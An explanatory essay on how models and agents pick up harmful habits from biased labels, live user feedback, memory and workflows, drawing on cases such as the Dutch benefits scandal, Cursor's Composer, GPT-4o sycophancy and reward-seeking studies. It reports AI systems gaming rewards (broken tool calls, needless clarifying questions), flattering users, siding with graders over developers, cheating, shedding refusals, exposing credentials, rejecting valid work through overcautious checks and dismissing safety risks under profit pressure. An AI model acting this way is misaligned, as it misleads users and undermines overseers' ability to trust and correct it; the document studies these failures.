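In November 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for unlawfully processing applicants' dual nationality, including in the risk model (Enforcement Tracker). The tax authority should have removed those data in 2014, but NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. In April 2022 the data protection authority issued a further fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The blacklist was a separate system, though it included some parents in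 the benefits case.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that the €2.75 million fine would return to the general budget that finances the tax authority. The fine put the breach on the public record, but taxpayers bore the cost, including the parents whom the authority had harmed. Supervision has since become more continuous. The finance ministry's *Beleidsreactie* (2025), a letter to parliament, describes the data protection regulator's special oversight of the tax authority since 2024. The regulator has also asked for a plan to test the tools that select people for checks.

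### Moody's and a model that people maintained

An organisation can also build its assumptions into a model by hand, as the credit rating agency Moody's did before the 2008 financial crisis. People designed and maintained its rating models and decided when to revise them, so the models did not learn by themselves.

In *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser studied how Moody's rated residential mortgage-backed securities, which are investments that pay out money from large pools of home loans. They used records from the official American inquiry into the financial crisis to follow two rating models between 2000 and 2007. They call such work an *algorithmic routine*, a repeated pattern in which people and algorithms each do part of the task. Moody's had to downgrade many securities it had rated highly, even though it had made changes to its routine. Such a routine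 should be easy to adapt, because staff can enter new data or change a formula.

Omidvar and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this failure:

- Staff made minor changes to the original model when the market had changed substantially.
- They recognised that conditions had changed but left the data inputs as they were, so old assumptions hardened.
- They relied on simulations to cover a future that nobody knew.
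- Different specialists took responsibility for different parts of the model.

A made-up example shows how a firm can keep revising a model without correcting it. Analysts assume that 5% of borrowers will default and that each default will lose 40% of the loan, so they expect a loss of 2% of the total lent. Lenders then stop checking incomes, and the true default rate rises to 20%, which would mean a loss of 8%. The analysts respond by simulating ten times as many possible futures. The results look more precise but still centre on 2%, because the person in charge of the simulation thinks someone else is responsible for updating the default rate.

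A model that retrained itself on recent loans would eventually have raised the 5%, but only after borrowers began to default. It would also have kept any assumption its designers had built into its structure. Omidvar and colleagues chose an extreme case, so their study shows how this kind of inertia can arise but not how common it is. Moody's also earned fees from the issuers of the securities it rated, which gave it another reason to keep generous assumptions.

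### When reviewers agree with the model

Many organisations have a person check a model's recommendations before acting on them. In principle, these checks are a good source of labels, because the next version can be trained on each correction. They stop being a good source when reviewers mostly agree with the recommendations and the organisation stores their agreement as though it were independent evidence.

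*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) reviews research on why people defer to software that advises them. In one laboratory study, participants had to catch faulty advice from a system that had previously worked well, and all of them checked it less thoroughly than they should have. Conditions at work can make this worse. Managers often expect staff to handle more cases once the software arrives, and employees with little say in its use may accept its suggestions, while others work around it.

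A benefits office's model might flag 100 claims, 40 of which contain an error. Suppose its reviewers examine 30 properly and confirm the other 70 unread. If the 30 are typical, the reviewers would find 12 errors and clear 18 claims. The office would then have 82 confirmed errors, but 42 of those claims would contain no error. By its records, the model would have been right about 82% of the flagged claims, when the true figure is 40%.

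The next version trains on those 82 labels and learns to flag similar good claims. The claims the model did not flag enter the records as correct because nobody opened them. The office can check for this by asking reviewers to judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims before they see any score. It should store those judgements separately.

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw background information about the patients as well as the software's prompt, so they could have favoured the sicker ones. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, although eligibility rules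 and other administrative factors also affected who joined.

### Recording employees at work

Some developers now want to train models on how people work as well as on the decisions they reach. Roytburg (2026) reported that in April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on its American employees' computers. A spokesman told Platformer that agents needed real examples of how people use computers, such as how they navigate dropdown menus (*The week that Meta employees became training data*). In the longer term, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them, according to Geo News' *Meta deploys surveillance software to track employees' screen activity*.

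Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They feared it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared it would help replace employees. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. Later that month an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Meta paused the programme, as Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. It was still suspended two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026).

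Very little is known about which habits, if any, carried over into Meta's models. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used the data to train its latest models. Bosworth reportedly told staff the same month that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta used the data for experiments or testing, but it has not explained what it did with the data.

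A recording of an employee's clicks may show that she ticked a box confirming she had read a policy without ever opening it. An agent trained to imitate her could learn to do the same. An employee who pauses the recording to handle a confidential document also removes an example of careful handling from the data. Comparing agents trained with and without the recordings would show whether such habits had carried over.

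### Is a biased model easier to correct than a biased routine?

Defenders of learned models can reply that the people they replace were biased too, and that a model's bias is easier to measure and correct. Human decisions do vary in ways that no official policy would endorse. Garcia-Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, found that about a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with applicants from one wage group and stricter than average with those from another. Garcia-Gomez estimated that a rejected applicant from the top third of earners would have a 13% chance of an award if a different, randomly chosen assessor took the case. For the bottom third, the chance was negligible, apparently because assessors were already about as lenient with those applicants as they could be.

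Researchers can measure bias in a human routine if they have enough decisions by enough people. Correcting it is harder, because every assessor would have to change. Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain a model with a different label and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a hospital's staff. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish the "retail" bias of individual officials from the "wholesale" bias of a system that handles everyone's case. Because one system handles every case, both its bias and any correction to it affect more people.

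Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual advantages in the health study, however. They could see the software's inputs and scores and knew what it predicted, whereas most such products are proprietary. They also had separate data on patients' health, and the manufacturer cooperated voluntarily. The Dutch model was technically no harder to correct than the American one, but it stayed in use for seven years. The parents, journalists and oversight bodies who had reason to correct it could not get meaningful information about it.

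Measuring a gap also does not show what caused it. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that the same data can fit several causal explanations, so researchers need experiments or outside knowledge to choose between them. The link between low income and risk in the Dutch model, for example, has more than one possible explanation.

The reply therefore holds where an independent reviewer can examine the model and compare its scores with an outcome that the routine did not produce, such as illness rather than spending. If the scores can be compared only with the organisation's own past decisions, a test will mostly measure how well the model has copied them. Even a successful correction changes only the decisions that the model influences. With a better label, more Black patients would enter the hospital's care programme, but the health system could still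 spend less on Black patients outside the programme than on equally sick White patients.

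## What happens when models are trained on the reactions of live users and audiences?

Obermeyer and colleagues could pick a better label for the hospital software because they had separate records of patients' health. A developer who trains on live reactions takes the label from whatever people do next, such as keeping a piece of code, typing an annoyed reply or pressing a thumbs-up button. These reactions are quick and plentiful, and they come from the system's users, but they leave out whatever those users don't notice or don't mind.

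### From reaction to release in five hours

Most developers of coding models train them in simulated environments, which can imitate a computer quite well but imitate the person directing the work much less well. Cursor avoids this problem by training Composer on real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how users' reactions lead to a new release. Cursor's software converts the reactions into rewards, and an algorithm adjusts all the model's weights accordingly. Cursor then runs the new version through tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing important has got worse. If the results are good, it releases that version and repeats the process.

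Cursor uses a five-hour cycle so that nearly all the reactions concern the version it is training. Training on reactions to an older version would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the starting rates, but the first two gains look modest.

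### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a fixed format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. Honest attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls are left out of the training data, so they are never penalized. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 100%, broken calls gain some of the probability that honest attempts lose. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

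The other evasion was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edit to penalise. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Some of those questions were presumably useful, since users do make ambiguous requests, but under this reward asking more never became a disadvantage. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

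One habit came from a rule about which examples to keep, and the other from a rule about what to score. Neither came from an instruction or from anything users wanted, so someone who audited only Composer's instructions would have missed both.

### Why a rewarded measure draws effort from other work

Employers faced this problem long before software developers did. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' test scores or encourage their curiosity, but a bonus can depend only on the scores.

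Let t₁ be effort on the measured task, t₂ effort on the unmeasured one, and b the bonus per unit of t₁. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise

b·t₁ − C(t₁, t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the work. Suppose that

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

The last two terms represent satisfaction in doing the job, and the product term makes each task more tiring as the worker does more of the other. Without a bonus, the worker puts 4 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 3 raises effort on the measured task to 8 and cuts effort on the unmeasured task to 2, although the employer never discouraged work on the unmeasured task.

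In a simple case with one measurable task, the employer's best bonus is

b = (v₁ − k·v₂) / (1 + R)

Here v₁ and v₂ are what a unit of measured effort and a unit of unmeasured effort are worth to the employer, and k is the unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. R grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk. In the example k is 0.5, so if curiosity is worth more than twice as much as test scores, any positive bonus does damage. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why many employers pay a fixed salary even when they could measure part of the work.

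A language model doesn't get tired, but making one response more likely makes others less likely, and a reply that asks a question often takes the place of one that edits code. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving far from its earlier version. This penalty works somewhat like the personal burden of effort on the worker, and up to a point it preserves good habits from earlier training that the new reward doesn't cover.

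The multitask model applies even when the measure is accurate, as test scores may be. Strong training can also make a measure inaccurate, which is a separate problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward and quality tend to rise together early in training, but further training pushes the model towards unusual outputs on which the score no longer tracks quality. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

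### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

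OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for candour and 0.9 for flattery. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.66, but if they make up 60%, the flattering reply does, at 0.78 to 0.70.

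OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but OpenAI used such trials to measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were much the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

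By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later report, OpenAI held itself responsible rather than its users, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

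### How a small preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply earns the same reward and every correction earns Δ less. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(βΔ)

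where β now stands for how hard training pushes towards reward. If the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and Δ is 0.5, a β of 2 raises the rate to 40% and a β of 4 raises it to 65%. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% with a β of 2, because it rarely produces the agreeing replies that training could amplify.

Real rewards vary within each group of replies, and the gap between the groups' average rewards determines whether agreement rises or falls only when β is small. When β is large, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing replies earn less on average. Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

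It is less certain whether people usually prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements about pairs of chatbot replies. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

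The average combines datasets with different gaps. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, where real users vote for the reply they like, is closer to live training with a thumbs-up button. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values, with annotators from five countries.

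Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other sources of agreement. Automated judges that stressed qualities such as empathy or supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement in one small model by 2.95 points, compared with judges that played those qualities down. Placing a matching user profile before the question raised such agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, without retraining.

Even justified agreement can cause trouble if a model learns to associate agreement in general with reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this kind of side effect, in which a trait that nobody rewards becomes more common because it tends to accompany one that somebody does. They describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

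change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which training multiplies the reply's weight, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov measures how closely w and z move together. Suppose a service agent apologises in 30% of its replies, and those replies happen to solve more problems, so each round of training multiplies their weight by 1.2 and leaves the rest unchanged. Apologies rise to 34% of replies after one round and 52% after five, although the apologies themselves solved nothing. Soubki and colleagues report that their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models.

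### Models trained to win an audience

Companies and campaigns also have reasons to train models on what persuades people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news events. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

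El and Zou then trained each model to reproduce the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. For each task, the models wrote messages about 1,024 new items, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

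| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

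The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 28.9%, from about 80 posts to 57, even though its posts became more popular. Across both training methods, 18 of the 20 comparisons showed an increase, despite instructions to stay truthful.

The gains in popularity were also small. The trained version of Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests against the original, where 50% would be a tie. In sales it won only 50.5%, yet misrepresentation still rose, so greater success with the audience doesn't fully explain the increase. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs, which makes the trade-off look more exact than it was.

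Real people reacted much as the simulated ones had. They compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version to the original in 520 of 925 cases. But neither audience received a product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product information did not mention. A real buyer could discover the mistake and return the case, and a seller who trained on returns as well as clicks might get a model that makes fewer unsupported claims.

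### Learning to follow the grader

Each trick so far exploits one feature of a reward. A model might instead learn a general strategy of working out what its *grader* (the process that scores it) favours and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does it behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

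To separate the two, the researchers made copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap widened from 16 points to 78. The test shows what this training can produce, but not how the released o3 behaved. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers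 also increased during the run.

The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks.

The variety of training tasks may affect whether a model learns to seek reward. Attention to the grader can help on every task, whereas a trick that exploits one task's scoring is useless on others. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

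How far such habits spread also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading. It misbehaved on those tests too once the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Good behavior in the absence of grading may therefore offer little protection in a product that asks for a rating after every conversation.

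None of these experiments trained a model on live users, but they are relevant because a live-training system also has a grader, the software that turns reactions into reward. Doing what that software rewards is different from serving the user.

### Do live users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, since every step from data collection to scoring can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the training process.

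The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it failed to do when Composer asked needless questions. Users could see that they were getting questions instead of code, but the reward kept favouring the questions until Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling.

Cursor's argument works best where users notice a harm and bear it themselves. A programmer whose new code won't run finds out quickly, loses time and has a reason to complain. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But if the code runs and contains a security hole, the programmer may keep it. The edit then counts as a success, even if months later the hole exposes the data of people who may never have heard of Composer.

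The GPT-4o case falls in between. Live use revealed within three days what OpenAI's tests had missed, which supports Cursor's view. But the trial users had liked the update, and someone the model encouraged in a rash decision might well have given it a thumbs-up. OpenAI's staff had to interpret the feedback and overrule the favourable ratings.

The retailer's customers have no reason to report the refund habit, because the retailer pays for it. Readers of a social media post with an inflated death toll probably won't notice the exaggeration. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears such harms, and that the organisation using the model may answer for them only if legally liable.

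Training on users' complaints can even make hidden harm more likely. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating an automated monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Users play the same role as the monitor when their complaints become negative rewards. Training on those complaints discourages broken code, but it may also favour code that only appears to work.

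Low rates of cheating in tests are therefore only partly reassuring. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security startup Gray Swan, which recorded how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 opportunities to cheat each day would do so about eight times a day.

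A deployer can fill part of the gap by scoring losses and harms that don't affect the raters. Refunds are easy to include because the retailer records them in its accounts. To include leaked data or misled readers, somebody would first have to look for the harm and trace it to the model.

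## How do agents pick up habits without being retrained?

Training on live users changes a model's weights, but an agent's behavior can also change a great deal while its weights stay fixed. The agent may act on notes saved from earlier tasks, follow a workflow that software has rewritten, or respond to a sales target in its current prompt. These effects are easy to confuse because each can make a model that did well in testing behave badly after deployment.

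A habit stored in memory or in a workflow builds up over many tasks, but a model can respond to pressure in a prompt as soon as it reads it. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports this immediate response in a simulated market where ten models chose internet memes to post. When the prompt made an agent's survival depend on a financial target, the share of harmful choices rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The models made those choices from the first round, and none showed a clear trend over later rounds.

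An investigator can usually separate the two by repeating a test with the memory emptied, and again with the suspect sentence removed.

### A memory of past successes

The update rule of Shao and colleagues covers an agent's workflow (the sequence of steps it follows) as well as its memory. Designers choose the rule to make the total

u(τ₁, r₁) + u(τ₂, r₂) + … + u(τₙ, rₙ)

as large as possible, where *u* usually measures how well the agent performed each task, given its record τ and feedback *r*. If refusing dangerous requests doesn't affect that score, an update that weakens refusals costs nothing.

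Shao and colleagues tested how memory affects a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds, the agent worked through a standard set of software repairs and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that produced harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%.

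The strategies came from ordinary repair work, so it is not obvious why they weakened refusals. They may have made the agent more likely to finish whatever coding task it received. The longer prompt may also have drawn the agent's attention away from safety. The experiment did not test for this by comparing the strategies with neutral text of the same length.

A second experiment used 40 constructed cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a history of actions and feedback, then a new request for which the action that had worked before was wrong. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, repeated what had worked before, against the interests of users or others affected, in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro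 most often.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows how readily models follow a misleading record, but not how often real work produces one. To see whether a habit could form without a prepared history, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, and tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The timing is only an illustration because the simulation used one agent and ten queries per test, but a manager watching for a gradual decline would have had no warning.

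### Harmless notes can add up

An agent's memory can cause harm even if nobody stores a bad example in it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that accumulated ordinary office records. They ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from the period before its collapse. Mistakes mounted for the agent with a memory, but also for one without, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. Simply counting mistakes over time would therefore have misled the researchers about the effect of memory.

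They therefore saved a frozen copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and asked the model the same 40 questions with each copy. They counted an answer as a failure only if it was unsafe, the same model answered safely without memory, and the unsafe content could have come from a retrieved note.

In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, failure rates rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that relied on recent ones. These figures overstate the danger of ordinary use because the researchers picked questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run. With randomly chosen questions, failure rates were lower but still rose. Shuffling the records left most of the rise in place, so their content mattered more than their order.

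An agent can make a false statement based on accurate records. In one case, an email gave an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another gave a colleague £25,000. The memory system summarised them as payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. A check of the two emails would have found no errors.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses *semantic drift* to mean that stored knowledge becomes less accurate, often through repeated summarising. It distinguishes this from *procedural drift*, in which a clumsy workaround becomes the agent's usual method, and *goal drift*, in which accumulated biases lead the agent away from its original instructions. The retailer's refund habit fits goal drift best.

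Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. Each agent had its own note in memory describing a routine job, and following the note exposed passwords or other credentials. The researchers left the note unchanged and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer work. Exposures became more common as the memory grew in all seven combinations of model and software platform. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, and no agent flagged the problem. This makes it more plausible that the volume of text itself contributed to the lost refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding experiment.

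Checking an agent's notes when it retrieves them can catch many of these failures before it answers. In the two simulated offices, a monitor that compared each question with the retrieved notes caught 97% and 98% of the failures. Its published scores imply that roughly half its warnings were false in the medical practice, and about three in five at the university. If an office sent every warning to a person, that person would spend much of their time reviewing harmless answers.

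### Newer models and simple remedies

Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. In the coding experiment, this raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and cut harmful code from 20.6% to 13.1%. Across the constructed cases, unsafe responses fell from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. In both settings, the agents still behaved much less safely than they did without memory.

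*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 40-case test on 11 newer models. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for six of them, averaged over the four fields.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
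| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 12.5% | 72.5% | 70% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in every case, so a capable model can read a misleading history without following it. The other ten models all became less safe with memory, and the reminder worked inconsistently. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses from 100% to zero in sales but left them at 100% in customer service.

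The newer results also complicate the original finding that models without memory made no unsafe choices. Ten of the 11 models made unsafe choices in 40% to 80% of the sales cases before they received any history. For GLM-4.7, memory raised the rate in sales from 80% to 100%, so the history accounts for at most 20 percentage points of that rate.

*MemEvoBench* adds biased feedback from a simulated user, who criticised cautious answers and praised risky shortcuts over three rounds. The agent stored both its answers and the feedback. In the question-and-answer tasks, Llama 3.3 70B gave misleading or unsafe answers 90% of the time in the third round, compared with 81% when it stored its answers without feedback. Both figures are high partly because the researchers had put misleading entries in the memory from the start.

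Adding safety instructions lowered the rate from 90% to 65%, and also giving the agent a tool for correcting its memories lowered it to 49%. When the stored notes described ways of carrying out a task, the rate fell only from 94% to 93% with instructions, and to 88% with the tool. An agent may find it easier to correct a false statement about medicine than to notice a missing check in a procedure that has always appeared to work.

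Absorbing material from the environment can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own instruction files. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked each with 30 web pages containing hidden commands. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model and from 1 to 0 for the strongest. Safety was the subject of 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts, so a forum focused on other topics might have had a different effect.

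### Habits in saved workflows

Some systems improve an agent by rewriting its workflow and keeping the version that scores best. Shao and colleagues ran such an optimiser for 20 iterations on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and then combined them. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%, and produced harmful code for 83.1% of them, up from 54.4%, even though the workflow looked innocuous.

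The combining step favoured detailed answers. When one draft simulated a connection to an attacker's server and another actually made the connection, the workflow chose the working version. As a rough calculation, if each draft had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always picked an answer over a refusal, the agent would refuse only if all three drafts were refusals. That would happen 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Instructing the combining step to consider safety raised the observed refusal rate only to 13.1%.

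Workflows can also become too cautious. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, had an optimiser revise customer-service workflows after failures on complex tasks. It kept adding checks, each of which could be sensible by itself. Together they led the agent to reject valid actions that looked slightly unusual, and it got worse at simple tasks it had previously handled. The researchers' remedy was to choose the new workflow *R* that minimises

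L(R) + λΩ(R, R_old)

where *L* is the error on the new tasks, Ω measures how far the workflow departs from what worked before, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. With GPT-5.1 as the optimiser, the penalty raised success on simple tasks from 41.8% to 52.8% and on complex tasks from 23.9% to 33.4%. However, it protects whatever the old workflow did. If the old workflow was already too generous with refunds, the penalty could preserve that as well.

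### A sentence about profit

Prompt pressure can influence an agent that has no interaction history. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one of three reports containing an ambiguous warning and an expert's reassurance. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the number was still below the threshold for telling the board.

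One version of the prompt stated no objective. Another added a paragraph that began "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and warned against needless escalation and missed risks. A third version also stated the costs of each mistake. With 50 runs of every combination, the experiment had 3,600 trials.

The profit paragraph raised the share of responses that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended informing the board fell by 13.9 points, from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out the consequences of both mistakes reduced these effects to 5.4 and 8.4 points. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their reasoning traces, with or without the paragraph. With it, they used profit to justify dismissing the risk in 36.1% of traces, up from 24.2%, and rated the same facts as less severe.

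These averages combine models that responded very differently. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk 20.7 points more often, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed. In a small follow-up, giving o4-mini more time to reason cut its shift from about 20 points to 3. The effect also depended on ambiguity, since every model escalated reports that described an obvious emergency. None of the eight models was among the strongest available by September 2026.

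The models may simply have obeyed an instruction to put profit first. In reply, So argues that an obedient model should also have responded to an equally forceful instruction to put safety first, which changed the dismissal rate by only 0.6 points. This reply is not conclusive, because a model may already assume that its employer cares about safety. In that case the safety instruction adds no new information, while the profit instruction changes the model's assumptions about what the employer wants.

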